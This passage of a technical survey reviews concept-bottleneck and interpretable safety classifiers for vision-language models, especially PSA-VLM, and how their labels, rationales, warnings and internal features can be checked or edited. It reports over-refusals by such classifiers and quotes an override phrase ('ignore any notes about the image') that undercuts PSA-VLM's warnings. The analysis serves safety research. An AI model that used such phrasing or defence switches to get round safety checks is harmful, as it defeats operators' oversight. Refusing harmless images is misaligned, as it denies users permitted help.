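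This design meets the strict condition and has far more than 19 possible messages. Its accuracy was 96.4% on CIFAR-10 (small images in ten classes), 93.7% on types of food and 76.9% on the 200 bird species, where Tapli and colleagues' best model reached 86.7%. On flowers, the caption model was 84.2% accurate, 15 points below HybridCBM, which also uses image features. These gaps suggest that captions often omit details needed to tell similar species apart, but the models have different encoders, which may account for some of the difference. The caption study also gives no result for an ordinary classifier built from the same parts.

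Cagliyan and colleagues call the design leakage-free by construction. The classifier reads only words, so it can't receive hidden numbers. But the captions might still mislead, because a VLM that recognised a species could describe how it usually looks, including a marking that isn't visible in the photograph. Removing the species name wouldn't remove that description, and the study doesn't measure how often this happens.

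The result weakens the claim that a general VLM needs an unreadable side channel. In principle, a VLM could answer questions from a readable description of the image that a user could check. The VLM would lose any details the description left out, which might matter far more for a question about a rare bird than for one about the weather. PSA-VLM's designers could also have used such a description only for deciding whether to refuse, since a few relevant details may be enough for that.

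### Two cases closer to PSA-VLM

*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, ICLR 2025) applies the design to text. Its classifiers were competitive with ordinary ones and sometimes more accurate. In generating free text, the team faced the same problem as Liu and colleagues: a short list of concepts can't determine every next word. They added unlabelled neurons alongside the concept neurons, and trained the unlabelled ones adversarially so that a classifier couldn't recover the concepts from them.

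This leaves a side channel for grammar and subject matter while discouraging it from duplicating the concepts. PSA-VLM does nothing similar, so its language model can detect a risk in the image features even if the classifiers miss it. That may make the system safer, but it also makes it harder to attribute a refusal to the concepts. Debot and Marra point out that removing duplicated information only partly solves the problem, because a model can still depend heavily on the other information in the side channel.

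For images, the nearest case to a safety classifier is Priv×ITM, from Baia and Cavallaro's *Image-guided Topic Modeling for Interpretable Privacy Classification* (2024). It predicts whether an image is private from short descriptions of its content. Baia and Cavallaro generated these descriptions from the images and a VLM's written accounts of them, and gave each a privacy score that reflects how people perceive such content. The classifier was five percentage points more accurate than the earlier interpretable method they compared it with, and about as accurate as the best opaque one.

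PSA-VLM has a single "privacy" type, while Priv×ITM has a set of descriptors. A person who disagrees with Priv×ITM can see which content led it to classify an image as private, just as the reviewer in the kitchen example could see the "injury" score. Priv×ITM's accuracy suggests that a bottleneck made of content descriptors can work for at least one kind of risk. Privacy may be an easier case than deception or political sensitivity, which depend more on facts outside the image.

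### Telling good concepts from leakage

Good concepts can preserve accuracy when they contain nearly everything the label depends on and the final rule can combine them. The x-ray properties come close to this, and the digits in MNIST-Addition meet it exactly. A bottleneck that matches an ordinary network's accuracy with incomplete concepts is more suspect, because the missing information must have reached the final rule some other way.

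Three comparisons help to identify the source of a model's accuracy. If accuracy survives independent training with yes-or-no concepts, the label predictor can't have learned to use hidden information in the concept scores. If accuracy collapses when meaningless names replace the concepts, the choice of concepts matters, although Tapli and colleagues' 60% shows that a partial fall isn't enough to establish this. If a model has a side channel, its accuracy in bottleneck mode shows how well it can predict from the concepts alone. None of the recent studies with the smallest accuracy gaps reports all three comparisons.

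PSA-VLM provides no evidence on how much accuracy is lost when predictions must pass through concepts. Its classifiers predict the type and level directly, and the model doesn't have to predict any further label from those two. Its ordinary answers can draw on the original image features, so good performance on everyday questions would not show that a concept bottleneck loses little accuracy.

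## Explanation: what the predicted concepts tell a person

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of an identity card and asks PSA-VLM to read out the number. The safety head predicts "privacy, high" and the model refuses. That prediction explains the refusal well only if it is correct, faithful and useful. It is correct if the picture poses a serious privacy risk by the researchers' own standard. It is faithful if it caused the refusal. It is useful if seeing it helps a person make a better decision, such as whether to appeal.

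A prediction can meet some of these requirements and fail others. If the model refuses to discuss a bus ticket because the safety head misclassified it as an identity card, the prediction is faithful but wrong. A correct and faithful label still doesn't help a user who already knew the picture showed an identity card.

### How often the labels are right

The PSA-VLM paper shows the accuracy of its classifiers only in a chart. In the SafeVLM paper, Liu and colleagues give the figures for the 7-billion-parameter model:

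| Test images | Type accuracy | Type F1 | Level accuracy | Level F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Pornography | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Cyberbullying | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| RTVLM | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The classifiers did worst on cyberbullying, where they chose the wrong type for about one image in seven.

The F1 scores suggest how the team built these tests. F1 combines precision (the share of the images given a label that deserve it) with recall (the share of the images deserving the label that receive it). If every image in a test set has the same correct label, precision is always 1 and recall equals the accuracy a, so

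$$F_1 = \frac{2a}{1+a}$$

For the cyberbullying types, this gives 1.72/1.86, or 0.92, which matches the table. The formula also reproduces the other five F1 scores for politics, pornography and cyberbullying, so each of those three sets probably contained only one type of risk, at one level.

A program that gave every image the same label would score 100% on a test set where all the images have that label. The classifiers' results are still informative, because the classifiers had to choose among several types and levels without information about which set an image came from. But high accuracy on images that all share one level doesn't show that a classifier can tell a serious risk from a mild one. RTVLM mixes several types of risk, so the 0.95 on that set is the most informative of the type scores.

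All four sets contain only risky images, so the table also provides little information about false alarms, which the team acknowledges occur. False alarms can matter more than missed cases when most images are harmless. Suppose 100 of 10,000 uploaded pictures are pornographic, and a classifier detects 99 of them but also flags 5% of the harmless ones. It would flag 495 harmless pictures, and only one in six of its flags would be correct.

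The team's choice of training data may have made false alarms more likely. They kept the clean samples in Stage I to about 3,000 because recognition of risky content declined when they added more. If they measured recognition on risky images alone, false alarms couldn't lower the score, so the comparison favoured classifiers that flag too readily.

The t-SNE plots have the same gap because they show only unsafe images, so a reader can't tell where harmless ones would fall. A painted nude, for example, might be in the middle of the pornography cluster.

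### Whether the label explains the answer

An operator who records PSA-VLM's warnings knows exactly what text the predicted risk type and level added to the question. According to Liu and colleagues, the warning at the lowest level is that the image "may contain" a certain danger, with an instruction to respond cautiously. The middle-level warning is firmer and, for most types, includes permission to refuse. The middle-level warning about discrimination doesn't include that permission, so if the model refused anyway, the operator would have reason to suspect that something besides the warning had contributed.

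A record of the warning shows only what the language model received, not whether the warning caused a refusal. The reply isn't much better evidence of that, because a refusal that mentions privacy may repeat a word from the warning even if the model would have refused without the warning.

The closest thing to a test of faithfulness is an experiment in which the team left out the safety head. The complete fine-tuned 7B model scored 6.82 out of 10 on pornography, while a version with the safety tokens but no safety head scored 1.61, so the head clearly matters for these images. But leaving it out removes both the classifiers and the warnings they trigger, so the experiment doesn't show whether the particular label made a difference. A general warning that the image might be dangerous could have worked just as well.

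Swapping the warnings would help settle this. A researcher could show the model a pornographic photograph with the privacy warning, then with the correct warning, and then with no warning. If the model refused the same way all three times, the predicted type would not explain the refusal. Liu and colleagues don't report such a test.

### Shortcuts and long lists of concepts

In a strict bottleneck, every prediction has to go through the concept scores, but a person who reads those scores can still misunderstand the model. For example, Stammer and colleagues acknowledge that AnyBottle copies any shortcut used by its teacher, the ordinary classifier that guides its choice of concepts.

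Suppose most pornographic training images carried the logo of one website. The teacher might learn to detect the logo, and the bottleneck would then select a pattern that responds to it. Someone naming this pattern from the images that activate it most might call it "nudity", since nearly all of them would show nudity. The explanation would accurately reflect the model's calculation but be wrong about what the model had detected.

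Stammer and colleagues argue that shortcuts should be easier to find in a small set of concepts, since a person can review a few dozen names but not thousands. Someone still has to review the names in a readable bottleneck, and Stammer and colleagues recommend that a person check any that software has proposed.

Tong, Salaun and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with gender in *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification*. Their model classified 20,792 photographs of people into 200 activities, such as frying and pedalling. GPT-3 generated the concepts, most of which were objects or places, and CLIP scored each photograph on them. In principle, a model given only "stove" and "kitchen" should be less able to associate cooking with women.

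The team measured how well an observer could guess a person's gender from the activity the model predicted. They then subtracted how well the observer could guess it from the true activities, with enough random errors added to match the model's performance. The difference, called bias amplification, was 8.19% for the concept model and 8.68% for an ordinary neural network using the same image encoder. The concept model was also less accurate, at 41.5% versus 44.1%. Few of the concepts concerned gender, so the team suspects that the concept scores leaked information about it.

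Another difficulty is that the concepts that contribute most to a prediction can seem to explain it without being enough to produce it. For one photograph, the model correctly predicted "frying" from 332 concepts. The strongest were sensible ones, including a stove, a kitchen and an oven, but the weakest 307 together contributed about as much as the strongest eight. When the researchers used only the top 25, the prediction changed to "cooking".

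Removing the concepts most closely associated with gender didn't solve the problem either, because the retrained model conveyed gender through other concepts. Training against an adversary that predicted gender worked better, and in its best results the team reduced bias by 28% with very little loss of accuracy.

PSA-VLM gives one type and one level, which are easier to read than a long list, but this short output can leave out just as much of the reason.

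### Do people decide better when they see the concepts?

In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) ran two studies to test whether these models help people make decisions. In one, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 people decided which of two sparrow species a photograph showed.

Each model used six yes-or-no concepts. The email concepts included "time pressure" and "reply request", and the bird concepts included "striped chest" and "white throat". The team trained the concept predictor and the final linear rule independently, so the label depended on the concepts as Koh and colleagues intended.

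The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four conditions. The first group had no help, the second saw only the model's label, the third saw the label and the detected concepts, and the fourth could also edit the concepts and see how the label changed. Everyone classified ten items without learning whether their answers were right. The model was correct on eight of the ten, and the five most accurate people in each condition won a £5 bonus.

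| Help from the model | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and concepts they could change | 83% | 83% |

On emails, all three kinds of help improved accuracy, with no significant difference among them. On sparrows, only the two groups that saw concepts did significantly better than people without help, but they didn't do significantly better than the label-only group. With concepts, people scored two or three points above the 80% that the model would have scored alone on these items.

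When the model misclassified an email, 68% of answers were right in the group that saw the concepts, compared with 55% in the group that saw only the label. This suggests that the concepts helped some people notice the mistake, although the difference was barely significant (p = 0.047). For the sparrows, the difference was not significant when the model was wrong, and the concepts mainly helped people when it was right.

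Participants changed wrong concepts more often than correct ones. With the sparrows, they changed 33% of the wrongly detected concepts and 5% of the correct ones. Their answers were right 88% of the time when they changed at least one concept and 79% of the time when they changed none. With the emails, they changed 22% of the wrong concepts and 9% of the correct ones, but their answers were no more accurate when they changed concepts.

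About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. Excluding them raised that group's accuracy on sparrows to 86%, significantly higher than with the label alone (p = 0.049). The people who used the feature may have been more motivated to begin with, but Bogani and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole gain, because excluding the same kind of participant made no difference in the email study.

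They conclude that concepts help most when people find the task hard, can easily check the concepts, and actively use them. This is plausible, but the birds were less familiar than the emails and their concepts were more objective, so comparing the two studies can't show which difference mattered more.

Seeing and correcting the concepts may also have lowered people's opinion of the model. In both studies, participants who changed concepts were less inclined than the label-only group to agree that the system could outperform a novice. Overall trust didn't differ significantly between the groups. A lower opinion may be appropriate, since the model is wrong on one item in five.

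PSA-VLM's types require interpretation, so they are more like the email concepts than like a striped chest. The sparrow results therefore support a bottleneck made of visible content more than one made of PSA-VLM's types.

### Written explanations of hateful memes

A written explanation can describe details and context that a fixed list of concepts leaves out. *Demystifying Hateful Content* (Hee and Lee, 2025) uses such explanations in IntMeme, which classifies memes as hateful or not. A frozen VLM captions the meme, then uses the caption and the words printed on the image to write three sentences about the meme's message and any prejudice it conveys.

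One encoder turns this interpretation into a vector I, and another turns the meme itself into a vector M. The classifier joins the two and computes

$$O = \text{Sigmoid}\big(W^{\top}[M, I] + b\big)$$

where W and b are learned weights. The VLM writes its interpretation without knowing the correct label, and the classifier uses that interpretation to reach its decision. This makes IntMeme's text more closely connected to the verdict than an explanation written afterwards.

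Hee and Lee report better results than seven earlier models on three datasets. They also ran a human evaluation in a simulated moderation process and conclude from it that the interpretations are useful in practice.

A moderator can find an interpretation useful even when the classifier didn't rely on it. Hee and Lee added the vector M because interpretations can be inaccurate, and M lets the classifier reach a verdict without relying on them. If the interpretation gets a joke wrong but the classifier corrects for it, the moderator sees an explanation that doesn't match the basis for the verdict. Replacing the interpretation while keeping the meme the same would show how often the verdict depends on the interpretation.

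In *When Safety Rationales Hallucinate*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) checked whether written explanations were true. They tested eight methods on four sets of images with text, including hateful memes. A language model divided each explanation into small visual claims, such as an object's colour or its position next to a person, and a verifier compared each claim with the image.

In the simplest method, the VLM explained its reasoning before giving a verdict. With the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, the image supported 73% to 81% of the visual claims, depending on the dataset. The larger 32B version did no better. These percentages depend on the verifier's accuracy, but they suggest that false details are common.

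More accurate verdicts didn't always come with better explanations. On one dataset, a method that added reasoning steps raised the 32B model's accuracy from 60.5% to 72.6%, but the share of supported claims fell from 69.1% to 59.1%.

Wang and colleagues then found that many explanations misinterpreted the image even when all their visual claims were true. Some correctly called a meme harmful but named the wrong target. The models were also more likely to label a harmless meme harmful than to miss real harm, so an over-refusal could come with an accurate description of the picture and a false account of its danger.

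Most of the false visual claims concerned attributes and relations, which SenBen's model also often missed. The team reduced these errors by rewarding a model for using tools, such as image cropping, only when they made its explanation more accurate. They report an improvement of about 20% over strong alternatives, with similar accuracy on the verdicts.

### A fixed label or a written rationale

LlavaGuard, an image-safety model that Helff and colleagues introduced in 2024, combines the two approaches. It gives each image a safety rating, a policy category and a written rationale. Wang and colleagues didn't test LlavaGuard, so their error rates may not apply to it.

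Labels are easier than rationales to check in bulk. A researcher can compare thousands of labels with the correct answers and count the mistakes, but has to break each rationale into separate claims before checking it. For a single image, a rationale can be easier to check because it can give the reviewer something specific to look for, such as a man pointing a gun at a cashier.

The advantage shrinks as the rationale grows. If each claim has a 75% chance of being true and errors are independent, all the claims in a four-claim rationale are true only 32% of the time. The reviewer has to check every claim and then decide whether the verdict still holds without the false ones.

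A rationale may also defend a verdict that the system reached in some other way. *ConsisGuard* (2026), a study of safety classifiers for text, cites evidence that models sometimes write their reasons after making a decision, or give reasons that have little connection to it. The study proposes that a rationale should apply the safety policy correctly and that the final decision should follow from the rationale.

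Some datasets deliberately include reasons written after the labels were assigned. *LLaVAShield* (2025) gave a model conversations that already had safety labels and instructed it to explain why each label applied, which meant justifying any wrong labels too. A classifier trained on such rationales could learn to justify its verdicts without learning to question whether they are right.

In the email study, people who saw only a wrong label followed it more often than people who also saw the concepts. But those concepts were six boxes marked as detected or not detected, and Bogani and colleagues didn't test prose. A fluent rationale still seems likely to persuade people more easily than a bare label when both are wrong, because it appears to offer evidence. False details in a well-written paragraph may also be harder to spot than a false concept in a box.

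*LPG* (2026), another text classifier, offers a compromise by identifying the specific policy clauses that the input violates. A clause is more precise than a broad category such as "illegal risk", and a reviewer can look it up without reading a long argument. For an image, the verdict would also have to list the visible content that violated the clause.

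## Control: changing the model's behaviour through its concepts

A reviewer who finds a wrong concept in an explanation may want to correct it and get a better answer. Researchers call this control, but they also use the word for two other operations.

| Kind of control | What a person changes | Inputs affected | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting a concept | One predicted value | One | Setting "injury" to 0 for the photograph of tomato sauce |
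| Changing a rule | What the system does when it predicts a concept | Every input with that concept | A hospital giving "injury" a weight of zero |
| Editing activations | Vectors inside the model | One or all | Weakening a pattern that stands for "gasoline" |

Correcting a concept changes the model's answer only if the answer depends on that concept. A rule change also needs a concept of the right breadth, because an operator can't permit nudity in art if the model has no separate concept for it. Editing activations requires finding a pattern that represents the concept and little else.

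### Correcting a concept for one input

Koh and colleagues tested corrections by replacing predicted concepts with their true values, as a radiologist might do while looking at an x-ray. Replacing two of the ten clinical properties reduced the typical error in the arthritis grade from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. The independently trained model was the least accurate of the three bottlenecks before correction, but corrections worked best on it. They worked less well when the final rule was linear, although a linear rule is easier to read. Corrections did not help a model trained to prioritise the grade far above the concepts.

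In the bird task, the team corrected related attributes together, in 28 groups such as wing colour. This raised the accuracy of the independently and sequentially trained models, but it didn't help the jointly trained model, which was the most accurate without corrections. The joint model passed raw scores to its final rule. A raw score has no obvious true value, so the researchers had to substitute a typically high or low one. Corrections helped a version of the joint model that passed on probabilities instead.

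These experiments used true values, but people make mistakes. In Bogani and colleagues' sparrow study, participants changed 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the correct ones. If e is the share of concepts that a model gets wrong, such changes improve the list only when

$$0.33\,e > 0.05\,(1-e)$$

This requires e to exceed about 13%. At the email study's rates of 22% and 9%, the threshold is 29%. If people kept these habits with a more accurate model, they would add more errors than they removed.

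Leakage can make even an accurate correction fail, as in Parisini and colleagues' example of a tumour grade that also encodes whether the cancer has spread.

### PSA-VLM's warnings as rules

PSA-VLM offers control mainly through rules that use the predicted type and level of risk to select a warning, which the system adds to the user's question. At the highest level, the warning includes the opening words of the refusal, with a blank for the reason. An operator can edit or delete any of these warnings without retraining the model. The operator could also correct a single prediction, for example by replacing "privacy, high" with "clean" for a bus ticket, but Liu and colleagues demonstrate only changes to the rules.

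An operator can use the model's concepts to turn off the defence against pornography alone and leave the others on. An operator can also decide whether the model reads CAPTCHAs, the distorted text that websites use to keep out automated visitors. A company might forbid this for legal reasons, while someone running a private, non-profit copy might allow it to improve the model's reading of text in images.

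However, pornography, CAPTCHAs and jailbreaks share the type "illegal risk" and its warnings, so deleting the warnings for one would delete them for all three. An operator could separate them by level only if the annotators happened to give them different levels. The team doesn't explain in the paper how it separated them for its examples, but it may have used a finer classifier or reworded the warnings.

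Switching off one category's warnings could also affect the other categories. If the program uses only the most probable type, a pornographic picture with a bullying caption gets a single warning, and switching off the illegal-risk warnings might leave it with none.

Users can also weaken control through text by contradicting the warning. The warning appears beside the user's own text, so a user who writes "ignore any notes about the image" gives the model a competing instruction. The control is therefore only as reliable as the language model is at following the warning.

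Deleting a warning also leaves the rest of the model unchanged, including any caution it learned in Stage II. For pornography this caution seems small, since the version without the safety head scored only slightly higher than the original LLaVA. An operator who removed the warnings would probably get back most of the original behaviour.

### Why the control equation is a heuristic

Liu and colleagues describe the control mechanism with this equation:

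$$p(S \mid c_t, c_l) = p(S \mid \text{Prompt}, c_t)\; p(\text{Prompt} \mid c_t)\; p(S \mid \text{Prompt}, c_l)\; p(\text{Prompt} \mid c_l)$$

Here c_t is the type of risk, c_l is its level, Prompt is the warning, and S stands for the safety embeddings that the language model uses. The equation conveys that both type and level matter, but it doesn't follow from the rules of probability. The correct expression considers every possible warning P and adds the results:

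$$p(S \mid c_t, c_l) = \sum_P p(S \mid P, c_t, c_l)\; p(P \mid c_t, c_l)$$

PSA-VLM has exactly one warning for each risky pair, so only one term of this sum is nonzero. The published equation instead counts S twice and includes a warning on the right side that doesn't appear on the left.

Suppose, for example, that S has only two values, "refuse" and "answer", and depends only on the warning. With the warning for "privacy, high", the model refuses with probability 0.9. The published equation squares both probabilities, giving 0.81 and 0.01. It then multiplies each by 1/3, the chance of this warning given the type if the three levels are equally common, and by 1/6, its chance given the level if the six types are equally common. The results add up to about 0.046 instead of 1. Rescaling them to add up to 1 doesn't help, because the probability of refusal would then be 0.99 instead of 0.9.

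The mistake doesn't affect the running system, which only looks up a text. But nobody can use the equation to predict how much changing the type or level would alter the answers.

### Six examples and no success rate

To illustrate control, Liu and colleagues show two answers for each type of risk, one with the defence on and one with it off. In the misleading-content example, a user asks whether a cake is stale because someone left it out too long. Without the defence, the model agrees that it is, but with the defence on, it replies that it can't tell from the image. Here the defence's warning improved the answer without causing a refusal.

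The fairness example is less encouraging because the model fails to explain a protest sign whether the operator turns the defence on or off. A woman holds the sign, which reads "I am not a virus", a slogan used against anti-Asian racism during the COVID-19 pandemic. With the defence off, the model wrongly suggests that she may have a virus. With it on, the model refuses to describe the picture because of potential bias.

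The paper doesn't report how often these switches work or how switching off one category affects the others. It reports results for only one rule change, a looser filter for MME, a test of ordinary abilities.

A proper test would turn off each of the six rules in turn and record how often the model refuses each of the six kinds of risky image, as well as harmless ones. Refusals should fall for the category whose rule is off and stay the same for all other images. The test would need 42 refusal rates and a baseline, which the team could have measured with its existing datasets.

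### Measuring controllability separately from detection

Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Safety Evaluation Should Measure Controllability Beyond Classification*, argue that safety benchmarks should include tests of this kind for signals inside the model. They propose a "controllability profile" with four axes:

- **Representation-level detectability:** whether a probe can tell from the model's internal vectors that an input is unsafe.
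- **Cross-modal specificity:** whether that signal depends on the image and text together, instead of on one of them.
- **Intervention sensitivity:** whether editing part of the internal vectors changes the signal or the model's answer.
- **Benign-preserving selectivity:** whether the same edit leaves safe inputs alone.

Park and colleagues don't combine the axes into a single score because a model can do well on one and badly on another. PSA-VLM's reported accuracy on types and levels is evidence of detection, and its six examples are evidence that changing the warnings can change an answer. The published results include nothing comparable to the selectivity test.

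The team applied the profile to the image-safety model LlavaGuard and to Qwen3.5-9B, a general VLM. They tested it on implicit toxicity, in which an image and text that each look harmless are harmful together. The examples came from MDIT-Bench, a dataset of benign, explicitly toxic and implicitly toxic inputs.

### Reading the signal

For each input, the researchers averaged the model's vectors at layer 24 and trained a small network to predict the class from the result. They trained a second probe on what remained after subtracting the effects of image and text alone:

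$$\mathbf{r} = \mathbf{h}_o - \mathbf{h}_v - \mathbf{h}_t + \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{ben}}$$

Here h_o comes from the original pair, h_v from the image alone and h_t from the text alone, and μ_ben is the average vector for benign pairs. If image and text contributed independently, subtracting both would leave little to distinguish the classes.

| What the probe received | Accuracy, random split | Accuracy, whole groups held out | Cross-modal specificity |
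|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard, full vector | 91.3% | 33.4% | 12.5% |
| LlavaGuard, remainder r | 98.3% | 98.4% | 88.9% |
| Qwen3.5, full vector | 87.7% | 88.2% | 3.7% |
| Qwen3.5, remainder r | 63.0% | 64.2% | 21.0% |

A random split can put closely related examples in both the training and test data. When the team held out whole groups, the accuracy of the probe on LlavaGuard's full vector fell to about chance level for three equally common classes. The probe on the remainder stayed accurate, and removing the image lowered the average probability it assigned to implicit toxicity from 0.862 to 0.017.

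The probe on Qwen's full vector remained accurate for new groups but hardly used the image. Its average probability of implicit toxicity was 0.824 with the text alone, slightly higher than the 0.812 for the original image-text pairs. Accuracy alone would therefore have overstated how well the probe recognised risks that depend on both image and text.

### Editing the signal

To find features to edit, Park and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder that describes each vector with 128 active features out of 16,384. They ranked the features by how strongly each one responded to the combination of image and text. A separate classifier then estimated the probability of each class from the features.

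Editing features changed the behaviour of both models. In LlavaGuard, deleting the top 5% of the relevant features reduced the probability of implicit toxicity from 87.3% to zero. Copying 30% of those features from toxic inputs into benign ones raised it from 9.4% to 83.7%. In Qwen, deleting 5% reduced the probability from 88.7% to 12.3%, but deleting 10% reduced it only to 37.3%, and deleting 20% or more reduced it only to 69.4%.

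The selectivity test separated the two models more clearly. The researchers set the highest-ranked features to zero and measured the probability of "implicit toxicity" for toxic inputs and of "benign" for benign ones. A good edit would make the first probability low and keep the second high.

| Features set to zero | LlavaGuard, toxic inputs | LlavaGuard, benign inputs | Qwen3.5, toxic inputs | Qwen3.5, benign inputs |
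|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 88.7% | 82.6% |
| 2 | 0.0% | 75.3% | 89.9% | 81.5% |
| 4 | 0.0% | 99.4% | 91.9% | 80.2% |
| 8 | 0.0% | 100.0% | 97.1% | 12.3% |
| 16 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.8% | 0.1% |
| 32 | 100.0% | 0.0% | 70.5% | 5.6% |

Only the LlavaGuard edits with four or eight features weakened the toxic signal without ruining the classification of benign inputs. In Qwen, small edits left the toxic signal in place, and larger ones ruined benign classification. Two broader edits weakened Qwen's toxic signal by 51 and 56 percentage points, but the edited model gave benign inputs less than a 4% probability of being benign.

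The ranking was also a poor guide to which feature to edit. Editing LlavaGuard's top-ranked feature had no measurable effect. Among the features the classifier used, editing the highest-ranked one removed the toxic signal but also made every benign input look toxic. Editing the sixth-ranked one removed the signal without this side effect.

Editing that sixth feature may push LlavaGuard towards "benign" for inputs in general. The edit raised the probability of "benign" for benign inputs from 78% to 100%, but an edit that made the classifier call everything benign would also reach 100%. Results for explicitly toxic inputs would help to rule this out, and the paper's tests of selectivity don't include them.

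### From the internal signal to the answer

Lowering an internal signal of toxicity doesn't necessarily make a model safer. A model that no longer represents a request as harmful might be more willing to help with it. Park and colleagues therefore tested LlavaGuard's written answers separately, using a gentler edit at layer 24:

$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{h} - \alpha \sum_\ell (\mathbf{h}^\top \mathbf{d}_\ell)\, \mathbf{d}_\ell$$

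Each d is the direction of one selected feature, and α sets how much of the vector's component along d the edit removes. The team used 200 HoliSafe cases in which a safe image and safe text are dangerous together, and 200 in which the combination is harmless. Two language models judged the answers.

| Strength of edit (α) | Dangerous cases judged unsafe, GPT-5.2 | Dangerous cases judged unsafe, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Failures on harmless cases |
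|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.5% | 91.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.5 | 94.5% | 86.5% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 92.0% | 83.5% | 0.0% |

The full edit removed seven unsafe answers out of 200 according to one judge and 15 according to the other, but LlavaGuard still failed in more than four-fifths of the dangerous cases. The improvement was much smaller than the drop in the internal signal in the earlier tests. Park and colleagues point out that the earlier edits changed the features directly, while the one used for the answers was weaker. They add that later steps in writing the answer can compensate for a change at one layer, and that a judge's yes-or-no verdict doesn't capture small improvements.

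The study covers two models with different purposes, one layer in each and one way of finding features. It shows that a probe can read a signal accurately even when the available edits can't change it cleanly, though some other method might control Qwen's safety signal. The profile also requires access to a model's internal vectors, which outside users of a commercial model don't normally have.

### Adding concept neurons to LLaVA's image encoder

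How readable a feature is and how well it controls the model also differ for ordinary visual concepts. Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features, which they call neurons, on the CLIP encoder used by LLaVA-1.5. They gave each neuron two scores. The interpretability score measures how closely the neuron's activity across many images matches a named concept. The steerability score measures how close LLaVA's one-word description of a white image is to the neuron's name when the neuron is forced to a high value.

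While 38.7% of the neurons scored above average for interpretability and 43.9% for steerability, only 18.8% scored above average on both. If the two scores were unrelated, the figure would have been about 17%, so a neuron's interpretability is a weak predictor of whether it can steer the model. The autoencoder also lacked neurons for many concepts that a user might want, including 27% to 45% of those in two lists related to its training images.

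The team's remedy, the concept bottleneck sparse autoencoder (CB-SAE), keeps the 30,000 neurons with the best combined scores and adds about 2,200 for missing concepts from a user-chosen list. The new neurons are trained to help reconstruct the original image features, to respond when CLIP detects their concept, and to make that concept recognisable in the reconstructed features. The last objective is meant to make them useful for steering.

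| Neurons in LLaVA-1.5 | Interpretability | Steerability, white image |
|---|---|---|
| Original autoencoder | 0.154 | 0.203 |
| Neurons the team kept | 0.238 | 0.252 |
| New concept neurons | 0.323 | 0.219 |
| Complete CB-SAE | 0.244 | 0.250 |

Across three image and language systems, interpretability rose by an average of 32.1% and steerability by 14.5%. But in LLaVA-1.5, steerability improved mainly because the team discarded weak neurons. The new concept neurons steer the model less well than the old ones the team kept, although they are easier to interpret. Some fail completely, such as the "canine" neuron, which made LLaVA answer "computer" when turned up.

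Steerability also depends on the model that receives the image features. For 1,329 concepts that the team tested in both LLaVA and an image generator, the two steerability scores had a correlation of only 0.06. A developer who moved a set of concepts to another model would have to retest the controls.

The effect on ordinary performance appears small, but the evidence is narrow. CLIP classified 73.78% of ImageNet photographs correctly with features reconstructed by the CB-SAE, compared with 74.07% with those from the original autoencoder. When Kulkarni and colleagues chose neurons for steerability alone, accuracy fell to 70.99%. They report no results on LLaVA's usual question-answering benchmarks and no safety test. Getting a model to output "bread" for a white image is also easier than suppressing "weapon" in its description of a crowded photograph without changing the rest of the description.

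### A concept dictionary for robots

The largest measured effects on safety come from models that control robots. These vision-language-action models take an image and an instruction and produce movements. In *SAFE-Dict*, Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026) edit such a model's internal vector just before it outputs an action. They list PSA-VLM among earlier methods that suppress unsafe activations, but PSA-VLM's published control uses written warnings instead.

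SAFE-Dict first builds a dictionary of concepts. A VLM lists the objects in the robot's training tasks, such as a bowl or a can of gasoline. For each object, a language model writes about 40 instructions that mention it and assigns a harm weight w between 0 and 1. The researchers run these instructions through the robot's model and use principal component analysis to find one direction for each concept, which is the main direction of variation in the resulting vectors.

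What that direction represents depends on whether the analysis first subtracts the average. The usual form does, so it finds how the gasoline instructions differ from one another and discards what they share. The paper's theoretical argument uses a version that skips this step, which keeps what the gasoline instructions share but also whatever is common to all instructions. Either way, researchers have to test whether a direction has the meaning its name suggests.

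When the robot is in use, the method describes its internal vector h as a mixture of the directions in the dictionary D:

$$z^\star = \arg\min_z\; \lVert h - Dz\rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert z\rVert_1 + \beta \lVert z\rVert_2^2$$

The first term makes the mixture resemble h, the second keeps the number of active concepts small, and the third stabilises the result when directions overlap. The method then adds up w·|z| over the harmful concepts. If the total exceeds 0.85, it reduces the eight riskiest concepts by 60% and puts the vector back together:

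$$\tilde h = Dz' + (h - Dz^\star)$$

The part in brackets is everything the dictionary couldn't describe, which stays as it was.

Suppose the mixture contains 0.7 of "gasoline", 0.5 of "stove" and 0.8 of "bowl", with harm weights of 0.9, 0.5 and 0. The weighted total is 0.63 + 0.25 = 0.88, so the method intervenes. It cuts "gasoline" to 0.28 and "stove" to 0.20 but leaves "bowl" alone. An operator can read these numbers and change a weight, so the dictionary serves as a set of rules as well as a way of editing activations.

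Wen and colleagues compared the method with a fixed safety prompt, an instruction to avoid dangerous actions. Libero-Harm adds hazards to household tasks, such as putting a can of gasoline on a lit stove, and IS-Bench uses longer tasks in which dangers arise along the way.

| Test and model | Measure | No defence | Safety prompt | SAFE-Dict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-Harm, OpenVLA | Harmful tasks carried out | 84.7% | 41.2% | 7.8% |
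| Libero-Harm, OpenVLA | Ordinary tasks completed | 78.6% | 67.4% | 75.8% |
| Libero-Harm, π0.5 | Harmful tasks carried out | 86.3% | 44.5% | 9.1% |
| Libero-Harm, π0.5 | Ordinary tasks completed | 79.4% | 69.2% | 76.9% |
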